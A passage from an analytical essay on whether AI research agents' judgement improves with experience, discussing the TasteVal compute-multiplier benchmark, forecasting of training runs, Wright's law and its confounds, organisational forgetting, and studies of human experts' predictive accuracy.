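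Most single runs are too uneven for a fitted slope to mean much. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected progress curves of research agents from 13 public sources. A typical curve has long flat stretches and occasional jumps. Zhao and colleagues gave forecasters the first 5 to 20% of a run and had them predict the rest. Across 47 tasks, neither the strongest language models nor a dedicated curve-fitting method did better than assuming that the best score would never change again. When a run did stay flat, GPT-5.6 Sol had predicted an improvement in 81% of cases.

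The runs on a task were easier to predict together than individually. Given the first fifth of every run on a task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted the median final score with about a third less error than assuming no change. A simple baseline that treats later scores as further draws from the same pool did equally well. This is consistent with the agents sampling rather than learning, but it doesn't rule out learning. The language models were better than the baseline at identifying which tasks had the most room left for improvement, so the early curves contain information that the baseline misses.

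### TasteVal measures judgement in compute

An agent's final results depend on its judgement, but also on coding skill, luck and the amount of search. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should also identify where in the research process an agent gains or loses ground. It concludes that current agents behave more like engineering optimisers than autonomous researchers. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) takes the idea further by removing coding from the comparison and expressing the remaining differences in terms of compute.

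The model under test (the Researcher) describes each experiment in words to a coding agent (the Coder), which is always Claude Opus 4.8 with a single H100. Monitoring models reject any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and any report in which the Coder offers advice. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and sees its scores on a validation set, but its final score comes from a test set it never sees.

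The eight tasks include selecting pre-training data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and paid them to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt at each task became the expert baseline. The 20 models made six attempts at each task.

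A model's run and the expert's seldom finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. The compute multiplier is the expert's GPU-hours to reach that score divided by the model's. If the expert finishes on a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours, and a model passes 1 after 20 and ends on 1.5, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If another model ends on 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean over its runs on each task, then over tasks.

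Direct comparison with the expert fails for very weak models because they never reach the expert's first score. It is also of little use for very strong models because it doesn't measure how far they exceed the expert's last score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units using models they can measure on both scales.

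This calculation gives Claude Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.3, but its final scores average only 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Scores rise slowly late in a run, so even a small lead takes a long time to make up. If scores grew as the 0.16th power of compute, a 14% lead in score would be worth about 2.3 times the compute.

The trends differ for a similar reason. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores relative to the expert have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. Between GPT-5.2, released that December, and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score by about 60%. The compute multiplier helps a laboratory estimate how much it can do with its GPUs,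 but it is much less useful for predicting how much better the finished models will be.

A model can also have a high multiplier and still lack some of what people mean by judgement. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, whose multiplier is 1.7, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas, and found no component absent from the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so 40 GPU-hours may be too short a test of originality.

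Unlike most research, every task has a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation set from two models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, but if real, falls this large would matter for any claim about research in general.

### Predicting how experiments turn out

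Luck in a search improves the best result without improving predictions. Prediction is also useful because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it and save the compute. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four tasks. They gave each model descriptions of the task and the experiment, plus the run's earlier experiments and their scores, and asked it to predict the experiment's validation score.

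Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the run, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical step. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of about 0.21, because training and scoring vary randomly. They estimated this floor by running 24 of the experiments nine more times each. Models have now closed about half the distance between 0.61 and the floor. The error has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a much gentler trend than the recent one in the compute multiplier.

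Prediction accuracy is also a flawed measure of judgement. A good researcher spends compute on experiments whose results she can't foresee, so her predictions about her own experiments may become less accurate as she gets better at choosing them. A fair test has to ask everyone to predict the same experiments, as this one did. An accurate forecaster also doesn't necessarily ask good questions, a skill that Baig and colleagues came closer to testing.

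### Why the three-month doubling is not an experience curve

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, attribute to analyses of experimental research taste the claim that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months. The figure comes from TasteVal, which doesn't support so broad a claim because it gives the Researcher its problem instead of having it choose one. In Hall and Myers's own test, on political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

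The trend compares successive models by release date, so reading it as an experience curve would be another mistake. Opus 5.5 did not get its multiplier by running more TasteVal experiments than GPT-5.2. The two models differ in their training and probably in much else, and the trend does not isolate the effect of research experience.

How long a model thinks makes a large difference by itself. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. The multiplier rose to 2.11 when Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the model idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. The model had the same experience in each case, yet this range is wider than the gap between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5 at their highest settings.

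Even if judgement did grow as n^b, we could not determine b from a trend over time. If a model's experience n doubles every T months, its judgement doubles every T/b months. A three-month doubling in judgement would fit both the aircraft curve's exponent of 0.32, if experience doubled about once a month, and an exponent of 0.15, if experience doubled every two weeks. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how many experiments went into each model's experience, and TasteVal does not include that count.

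The benchmark does contain one case of learning by doing, among the human experts. The share of their proposed experiments that the monitor rejected was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten. Most rejections were for vague descriptions, so the experts were learning how to write for the Coder. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they were also learning to choose better experiments.

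### What would have to be measured

Measuring an experience curve for judgement requires testing one researcher repeatedly as its experience grows. The researcher could be an AI model that keeps what it learns, either in notes or by updating its weights, as it works through a long series of research problems. After 10, 20, 40 and 80 experiments, and so on, the experimenters would copy the model and give the copy a set of new problems, with the Coder, compute budget and limit on thinking held fixed. The copy's judgement J would be the compute that the inexperienced model needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the copy needs. The slope of J against n on logarithmic axes would be b. As a check, each copy could also predict the results of a fixed set of experiments.

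The experimenters would then discard the copy and let the original carry on. The original would never see the test problems, so the experimenters could reuse them at every stage. Human researchers can't be tested this way because they would remember the problems.

The design would need a control, such as a second model that does the same work but receives results from unrelated experiments. If the second model improved just as much, the gain would have come from longer notes or more practice with the format rather than from what the experiments showed. The design would also need several researchers, with a separate curve for each, because averaging the curves could produce a power law that none of the researchers follows.

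Noise could easily hide an improvement in judgement. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, almost a factor of four. If b were 0.15, a thousandfold increase in experience would raise judgement only 2.8-fold, which is less than the width of that interval. Testing every copy on the same tasks would help, because most of the uncertainty in TasteVal comes from differences between tasks, but eight tasks would probably still be too few to detect a shallow slope.

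The closest thing so far to such a curve is for predictions. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth, and added the three most similar past runs from a database to its prompt. With 17 runs in the database, this reduced the error by 10%, which they could not distinguish from no effect. With 1,726 runs, it reduced the error by 39%. If the error followed a power law between these two points, the exponent would be about 0.08 and the progress ratio 94%. The larger database helped because it was more likely to contain a close match. But GPT-5.6 Sol had not run any of these experiments and its weights did not change, so the curve shows how much a larger database helps a model that retains nothing between forecasts.

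## What counts as experience and how it is lost

A researcher's experience is harder to count than a factory's output. A laboratory can easily count the experiments it has run from its logs, but in a growing field that number is closely correlated with time, so a curve drawn against it may show only that things improve with time. The count also gives a crashed run the same weight as a discovery, and it never falls, even when old experiments stop being relevant.

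### Cumulative output and elapsed time

Imagine a laboratory that quadruples its cumulative experiments every year, while the compute it needs for a given result halves:

| Year | Cumulative experiments | Compute for a given result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 12.5 |

Wright's formula fits this record exactly, with b = 0.5. But the record would look the same if the compute halved every year however many experiments the laboratory ran, perhaps because better base models kept arriving and other laboratories kept publishing. In general, let cost fall at rate m and cumulative output grow at rate g:

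c = c₀·e^(−mt) and n = n₀·e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives

c = c₀·(n/n₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g, a relation that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Here m is 0.69 a year and g is 1.39, so b is 0.5. If output grows exponentially, any steady improvement produces an experience curve, whether or not anyone learns from the output.

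The two explanations lead to different predictions only when the laboratory departs from its trend. Suppose it had run enough extra experiments to reach 640,000 by year 3. The compute needed would be about 4 if all the improvement came from experience, still 12.5 if it all came with time, and about 7 if each supplied half of the yearly improvement.

In the mixed case, cost follows n^(−b)·e^(−at), where a is the rate of improvement from time alone, and the measured exponent is b + a/g. A laboratory that grows more slowly therefore appears to learn more from each doubling. With b at 0.25 and a at 0.35, the laboratory above measures 0.5, and one whose experiments double only once a year measures 0.75, although both learn equally well.

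Real technologies are close to this imaginary case. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and output data on each of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. For each past date, they fitted several proposed laws to the data up to then and compared the resulting forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate, even though the Wright's law forecasts had the advantage of using the actual later cumulative output. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents that Nagy and colleagues measured directly were close to m/g. A formula that used both time and cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped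 it from the comparison.

Experience and time are hard to separate partly because cumulative output grows more smoothly than output itself. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derive an approximate rule for this smoothing. If output grows at an average rate g with random fluctuations, the variance of growth in cumulative output is the variance of growth in output multiplied by tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 10% growth a year, this factor is about 0.05. In their data, the growth rate of primary aluminium output had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and that of cumulative output only 4. Booms and slumps in output barely affect the growth of cumulative output, so they give little evidence of whether cost follows experience or time. A laboratory that quadruples its experiments every year would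 keep 60% of the variance, because most of its experience is always recent. If its growth was irregular, it would have a better chance than an aluminium maker of distinguishing the effect of experience from that of time.

*Learning assessment and depreciation in learning* reports that fitting a model to the cumulative average cost produces a statistically significant learning effect even in randomly generated data. Plotting an agent's average score over all its experiments so far risks the same false result.

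Products whose cumulative output grows slowly give the strangest exponents. For milk production, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues used a measure of performance instead of cost, which improved by 2% a year while cumulative output grew by 0.7%. The fitted exponent is 2.59, which would mean that each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 83%. At that growth rate a doubling takes about a century, and dairy farming seems far more likely to have improved for reasons unrelated to how much milk had been produced.

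### What wartime production adds

To separate experience from time, researchers need output that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such output in American military production during the Second World War, when orders depended far more on the needs of the battlefield than on price. Ford's M-20 armoured car is their clearest example. Monthly output rose from zero in May 1943 to a peak of 400 that September, then fell sharply by the following spring. Hours per car kept falling throughout, roughly in line with cumulative output. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when production was scaled down, and he rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that his finding does not generalise to their data.

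They asked whether cost fell faster in periods when experience grew faster. After accounting for experience, they attributed any remaining steady decline to a time trend.

| Data | Number of series | Exponent for experience | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 0.06 | 60% |
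| Contract price indices | 7 | 0.11 | 54% |

In the labour data, hours per unit fell by an average of 6.6% a month, and 2.2 percentage points of that would have happened with no growth in experience. A conventional regression on the same data, without a time trend, gives an exponent of 0.33, almost exactly Wright's.

The result for labour hours is the most secure. It holds when each product is given its own time trend, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappears. The split between experience and time also depends on how much output the researchers assume took place before their records begin. If they had overestimated that output 20-fold, time would explain the entire decline in contract prices. "Experience" here covers anything that grows with a product's cumulative output, including research spending, for which they had no product-level data. The share attributed to experience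 may therefore include much that did not come from workers and managers learning on the job.

These exponents would shrink the advantage of the thousand copies. With 500 times a human researcher's experience, they would have 7.4 times her judgement at an exponent of 0.32, but 3.9 times at 0.22 and 1.4 times at 0.06. None of these exponents was measured on research. A similar study of AI laboratories would need its own disruption, such as a delayed data centre that halved the number of experiments for six months while published knowledge and base models kept improving.

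### Capital that looks like learning

Capital, like time, can grow alongside experience. American yards built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in large numbers during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each ship fell steeply. In 1965 Rapping attributed the fall to what the yards and their workers had learned from production. Thompson later gathered better data on the yards' capital. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recount, he found that earlier work had overestimated learning by doing, and that labour productivity had risen mostly because the yards had more capital. Labour hours per ship fall when a crane replaces workers, even if the remaining workers are no more skilled.

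Compute can mislead in the same way when a laboratory measures its progress per experiment. A larger experiment can use a model closer to the size that matters, or repeat each comparison with enough random seeds to give a clear answer, so its result is more useful even if the researcher chose it no better than before. Suppose progress per experiment is proportional to n^0.1 × k^0.3, where the first factor comes from improving judgement and k is the compute behind each experiment. If k doubles whenever n doubles, the fitted exponent against n is 0.4, and three quarters of it comes from hardware. TasteVal avoids this error by counting GPU-hours instead of experiments, so a larger run uses more of the budget. The two effects are usually hard to separate in a laboratory's own history, because its experiments and its data centres have grown together.

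A plant can also benefit from learning done elsewhere when it installs new equipment. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a plant-level study by Bahk and Gort in which the effect of calendar time vanished, or even reversed, once the researchers accounted for how modern each plant's capital was. This implies that individual plants gain from what their industry learns through new machines. A laboratory that adopts a new base model likewise gains some of what other people learned while building it. That may well improve the laboratory's research judgement, but the improvement would be just as large if the laboratory had run no experiments of its own.

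### One unit of research experience

An experience curve can have the right slope, b, even if some experiments are more informative than others. If a fixed share of runs crashes, counting the crashes multiplies the number of experiments, n, by a constant, which changes the curve's coefficient but not its slope. About 210 of the roughly 910 experiments that SkyPilot's agent submitted gave no valid result, but this would not distort b if the proportion had stayed the same throughout. The slope is wrong when the amount learned per experiment changes over the course of the research.

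The estimated exponent depends heavily on how sweeps are counted. Suppose a researcher designs 100 experiments one by one, then runs nine sweeps of 100 settings each, and her judgement improves by 10% over the nine sweeps. If every run counts as one unit, her experience has grown from 100 to 1,000 and the exponent is 0.04, which implies almost no learning from experience. If each sweep counts as one experiment because it answers one question, her experience has grown from 100 to 109 and the exponent is 1.1, which implies very rapid learning. The right count is probably in between, because loss usually varies smoothly with a setting such as the learning rate, so eight well-spaced runs might reveal nearly everything that the hundred do. Counting each sweep as eight experiments gives an exponent of 0.18.

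A researcher learns something from a duplicate run if it has a new random seed, but she learns less from each further duplicate. Suppose her uncertainty about the effect of a new data mix has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a single run measures the effect with a standard error of 1 point. By Bayes' rule, n runs reduce the variance of her uncertainty from 4 to 4/(1 + 4n), which gives her ½·log₂(1 + 4n) bits of information. She gains 1.16 bits from the first run and 0.42 from the second. A hundred runs give her 4.3 bits, less than four times as much as the first run alone. The duplicates may also help her measure how noisy the test is, which is useful in every later experiment that uses it.

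Whether a crashed run counts as experience depends on why it crashed. A run that stops because a machine lost power provides no information about the method under test. A run that stops because the loss shot upwards at a high learning rate reveals a limit, and may be among the more informative runs of the week. An automatic log could easily record both as "failed" and omit the cause.

A researcher seems to learn the most from a surprising failure, though much of what she could learn depends on whether she looks into the cause. If she was 95% sure that a method would work, its success gives her 0.07 bits of information and its failure gives her 4.3. But the failure may be due to a bug in her code. Suppose a bad method always fails and a good one fails 10% of the time because of a mistake in the experiment. After one failure, the probability that the method is bad has risen from 5% to only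 34%, so a mistake is still the more likely explanation. A researcher who spends two days tracing the failure gains much more experience from the same experiment than one who logs it and moves on.

Analysts of physical technologies also have to choose a unit. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching space, measures experience by cumulative payload capacity rather than launches. On that measure, a 1% increase in experience goes with a 0.34% fall in cost per kilogram, close to the aircraft curve. The research equivalent of payload is compute. If a laboratory doubles both its cumulative experiments and its compute per experiment each year, its cumulative compute quadruples each year, and by Sahal's identity the exponent against compute is half the exponent against experiments. In this case, applying an exponent measured in one unit to growth in the other would make the forecast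 rate of improvement wrong by a factor of two.

Experience also includes whatever was gained before the counting began. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimate this for industrial products by assuming that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data, which makes earlier output equal to the first year's output divided by the growth rate. A product whose output grows 1% a year is therefore credited with 100 times its first year's output. This formula makes little sense for an AI model, which runs no experiments before its release but has learned from a vast written record of other people's. Suppose that record is worth 1,000 of the model's own experiments, and judgement is proportional to (1,000 + n)^0.32, where n is the number of experiments the model has run. A curve fitted against n alone, between the 10th and 100th experiments, then has an exponent of only 0.012. An observer would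 conclude that the model hardly learns from experience, but the exponent is low because the new experiments add little to what the model started with.

Effective experience is meant to deal with all these cases by weighting each experiment by how much it taught and how far it still applies. The weights need to be set independently of the judgement curve. If an analyst gives an experiment a high weight because judgement improved after it, experience and judgement will rise together by construction, and no result could count against the curve. One independent method would be to have the researcher state what she expects before each run, then base the weight on how much the result changes her expectations about a fixed list of other experiments. That would give duplicates and power cuts little weight without anyone deciding case by case.

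### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

The weights may also fall with age. Studies of organisational forgetting usually replace cumulative output with a stock that shrinks by a fixed share each month:

S_t = r·S_(t−1) + q_t

Here q_t is output in month t and r is the share of existing experience that is retained from one month to the next. When r = 1, this is the ordinary experience curve.

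Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded from the Liberty shipyards that knowledge depreciates rapidly and that cumulative output significantly overstates how long learning lasts. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, as putting their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3 and 14% of its experience after a year. Argote and colleagues found that hiring and firing made no significant difference to productivity, which suggests that staff turnover does not explain the loss.

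In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records in the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships that each yard was building. His rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier estimates, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6% a month, at which a yard would still lose between 30 and 50% of its experience in a year. Either way, the most famous case of rapid forgetting seems to be due in large part to gaps in the original data, as was the most famous case of learning.

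The evidence from aircraft is stronger, though also disputed. Benkard's estimates for the Lockheed L-1011 imply that the company lost roughly 40% of its experience each year. He could detect the loss because demand for airliners was volatile. He argued that data from a military programme with steady production might fit either a 20% saving per doubling with no forgetting or a 25% saving with 5% forgetting.

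*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a more mundane explanation from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. They first looked at strikes, when assembly workers are away but managers stay. Costs of both the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal, which suggests that individuals got rusty but the organisation forgot little. They then modelled production with variables that earlier studies had left out, such as strikes and parts shortages. For the MD-80, these accounted for the rise in cost that could have been mistaken for forgetting. Their case is weaker for the L-1011, the aircraft on which Benkard's result depends, because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a proxy. Strikes are also short, so their effect is little evidence of what a company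 would remember after making something else for three years.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that a model in which 9% of experience is lost each month, leaving 32% after a year, best fitted the wartime data on labour hours. This model fitted only slightly better than one without forgetting, but it raised the share of progress attributed to time from 33% to 46%. The data therefore cannot fully distinguish forgetting from outside progress, and someone who assumes that experience lasts forever may credit it with improvements that had other causes.

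An AI model's weights and notes do not fade while it is idle, but it can still lose experience when a laboratory replaces it with a successor that never saw its experiments, or when its notes become too long for it to read at once. Research experience can also depreciate without being forgotten, because a researcher may remember an old experiment perfectly and find that it no longer helps. A shipyard building one standard design mostly avoids this problem.

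### Research taste as a stock

Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher who has written about exploration in science, treats research taste as a kind of capital. He defines taste as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, so that someone with twice the taste proposes and runs useful experiments twice as often. Researchers build taste by observing experiments, their own or other people's, although he thinks reading about an experiment teaches less than running it. Their taste loses value as they forget or lose touch and, especially in fast-moving fields, as the frontier moves away from the experiments that formed their intuitions.

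On Sourbut's account, even clever people need more experiments, or a way to learn more from each one, to develop much better taste. Extra reasoning about which experiment to run also helps, but he expects its returns to diminish sharply until new results come in. He supports this view with argument and analogy but offers no measurements. Still, his account makes the vague worry that experience goes stale specific enough to calculate its consequences.

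Let S be the stock of effective experience, e the effective experience gained each year, and δ the rate at which the stock loses value. Then

dS/dt = e − δS

(Sourbut notes that parallel experiments teach less than sequential ones, which would lower e.) The stock stops growing when gains equal losses, at

S = e/δ

With 100 effective experiments a year and δ at 0.5, the stock settles at 200. After thirty years at this rate, a researcher has run 3,000 experiments but has no more useful experience than she had after about ten years. From any starting point, the gap to the steady state halves every 0.69/δ years, or about 17 months here.

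Now suppose automated researchers raise the rate to 1,000 a year. If the frontier moves no faster than before, the stock eventually rises tenfold, to 2,000. But the purpose of the experiments is to move the frontier. Let δ grow as e^φ, where φ measures how strongly the pace of experiments affects the pace at which old ones become obsolete. The steady state is then proportional to e^(1−φ), and judgement, if it follows the stock with the aircraft exponent of 0.32, changes as the last column shows:

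| φ | δ after a tenfold rise in experiments | Steady-state stock | Time to lose half of old experience | Judgement compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 17 months | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 632 | 5 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 7 weeks | The same |

In the last row, running ten times as many experiments leaves judgement unchanged. Research would still go faster, because the laboratory would run more experiments without its judgement getting worse. But the gains would not compound as they do in the original argument, where running more experiments also makes each later experiment better chosen.

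A delay could hide this at first. If the frontier took a year to respond, the stock would climb from 200 to about 900 in that year, and judgement would rise by 60%. Once δ reached 5, the stock would fall back to about 260 within six months. Anyone who measured the experience curve during the first year would find a clearly positive slope and might expect it to continue.

A single laboratory can gain from running more experiments even when the field as a whole does not. Suppose φ is 1 for the field and one laboratory runs 5% of the field's experiments. If that laboratory alone increases its experiments tenfold, the field's total rises by 45%, so δ goes from 0.5 to about 0.73 and the laboratory's stock of experience increases almost sevenfold. If every laboratory does the same, none of them gains. Evidence that one laboratory's judgement improved with its computing budget would therefore not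 show what happens when all budgets grow.

A single decay rate δ is probably too simple. Sourbut separates general principles of exploration, which carry over between fields to some extent, from taste in a particular domain, which doesn't. For example, the habit of measuring noise before trusting a small gain will stay useful much longer than a feel for one architecture's best learning rate. Suppose half of what a researcher learns decays at 0.05 a year and the other half at 0.5. If she runs 100 experiments a year, her stock of experience levels off at 1,000 experiments' worth of the durable kind and 100 of the perishable kind. If she runs ten times as many experiments and only the perishable half decays ten times faster, the total eventually rises ninefold. But durable experience builds up slowly, so after five years the total is only 2.8 times its old level. Automated researchers would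 gain most from lessons that stay true for decades, but those gains would be hard to see in a study lasting a few months.

Steady exponential growth conceals depreciation as thoroughly as it conceals the effect of time. If e grows at rate g and δ stays fixed, the stock settles into growing at rate g as well, and is always the same fraction of the cumulative count:

S/n = g/(g + δ)

For the laboratory that quadruples its experiments each year, that fraction is 74% with δ at 0.5 and 22% with δ at 5. The slope of judgement against n is the same in both cases as it is with no depreciation, because a constant fraction changes only the coefficient. This is a more extreme version of Benkard's point about military aircraft. The difference appears if the laboratory's budget levels off. The plain count n keeps rising, so the fitted curve predicts improvement without end. With δ at 0.5, however, the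 stock rises another 3.8-fold and stops, and judgement ends up about 50% higher than when the budget levelled off.

Nobody has yet estimated δ for AI research, so all these rates are illustrative. Researchers could start to estimate it from existing training runs. Zhao and colleagues improved a model's forecasts of training runs by showing it similar past runs, and the same method could compare past runs of different ages. If two-year-old runs reduced forecast error half as much as the same number of new ones, that would give a first indication of how quickly experiments lose their value, at least for predicting results.

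## Whether human research judgement grows with experience

Experience can lose its value only if it built judgement. Human researchers are a good test of whether it does, since many have run experiments for decades. Senior researchers seem to choose better projects than students do, but they also have more money and staff and are better known, and their peers with poor judgement may have left the field.

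### When experience improves intuition

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman held opposite views of expertise. Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were remarkably good, while Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident judgements were often wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available at the time reliably indicate what will happen, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can recognise an infection before a blood test confirms it, because the signs are real and the nurses see many sick infants. Experience helps a stock picker much less, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that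 would predict it.

AI research includes work close to both extremes. A five-minute training run of the kind in Karpathy's autoresearch project meets the conditions far better than a two-year research programme:

| | Five-minute training run | Two-year research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | The same settings give nearly the same loss | The outcome also depends on rivals, staff and funding |
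| Delay before feedback | Five minutes | Two years, and often longer before its importance is clear |
| Clarity of feedback | One number | Colleagues may disagree about whether it succeeded |
| Outcomes seen | About 400 in a 40-hour week on one GPU | About 20 in a 40-year career |

Even if judgement about short runs and judgement about whole programmes both followed the 80% aircraft curve, the outcomes of 400 short runs would improve the first nearly sevenfold, while the outcomes of 20 programmes would improve the second only 2.6-fold. A researcher's judgement could therefore improve more for short runs in a week than for whole programmes over her career.

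Feedback on a programme can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had a feeling for which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A laboratory head who assigns her best staff and most of her GPUs to her favourite projects will similarly find that they tend to succeed, and she never learns how the projects she rejected would have turned out.

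Skill in one part of a job does not always extend to the rest. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. TasteVal's human experts learned within a single run to write instructions that the monitor would accept, but they got immediate feedback on those instructions. Success at tuning training runs may make a researcher confident about choosing projects, which she has had far less chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot tell from their own confidence whether an intuition comes from skill.

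### Predicting the results of experiments

Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky found that experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes badly when they relied on intuition. Nearly every experimental scientist has to choose sample sizes and so has chances to learn the skill on the job. But running more experiments may not correct the mistake, because when a sample is too small to detect an effect, the result looks much the same as if there were no effect.

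DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested how well academics could forecast the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, each under one of 18 treatments meant to motivate them, such as bonuses, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the average scores for three treatments and asked them to predict the other 15. The average expert was off by 169 points per treatment, or about 9% of a typical score. The average of all their forecasts was off by 93 points and beat 96% of the individual experts.

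Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited experts were the most accurate. Neither an expert's field nor experience with the same online workforce made a difference. Experts who had published on the topic of a treatment were no better at predicting its result, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5%. If error fell along the aircraft curve, an expert who had done five times as many relevant studies would make errors 40% smaller. Even with the exponent of 0.06 found for wartime munitions costs, the errors would be 9% smaller.

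Students and online workers predicted the scores less accurately than the experts did, but ranked the treatments about as well. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts'. Someone deciding which of several ideas to try needs the ranking more than the exact scores. Some individuals were consistently better forecasters than others, since accuracy on one simple treatment predicted accuracy on the rest. However, an academic's career did not indicate how accurate their forecasts would be.

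Forecasts are better evidence of judgement than publications, because a large budget or a talented student cannot make a forecast more accurate. But the task was artificial, and the experts spent only about 21 minutes on the whole survey. None of them had practised predicting how fast people press keys, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions there was little reason to expect skill. The study also compared different people at one time rather than following anyone's judgement over a career. The PhD students ranked the treatments better than the professors did, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that the professors had all made most of their gains as students.

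A larger study, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), makes the artificial task a less likely explanation. It analysed more than 53,000 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters with expertise in the relevant field were again no more accurate than those without it, and academics were only slightly more accurate than other people. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better, but repeat forecasters in general did not, so the panel's advantage may come from motivation or selection rather than practice.

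### Impact over a career

If judgement improves with experience, a researcher's later work should on average be better than her earlier work. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked for such a change among 2,887 physicists. They measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. Most physicists published it in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they wrote each year explains this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the impact values among each physicist's papers and kept the publication dates, the timing of the most-cited papers looked the same.

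They proposed that a paper's impact is

c = Q·p

where p is the potential of the project, which varies by luck in the same way for everyone, and Q is a factor specific to the scientist. A scientist with a high Q gets more citations from an equally promising project. Averaging the logarithm of c over many papers removes most of the luck and leaves an estimate of Q. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately for the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers. In 95.1% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than they would if the papers had come in random order.

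An experience curve predicts that Q rises over a scientist's career. Suppose Q grows as n^b, where n is the number of papers she has written so far, and she writes N papers in all. The average of ln n is about ln(N/2) − 1 over the first half of her papers and ln(2N) − 1 over the second half. The difference is ln 4, so her estimated Q should be 4^b times as high in the second half, however many papers she writes. That is a rise of 56% for the aircraft exponent of 0.32, 23% for an exponent of 0.15 and 9% for 0.06.

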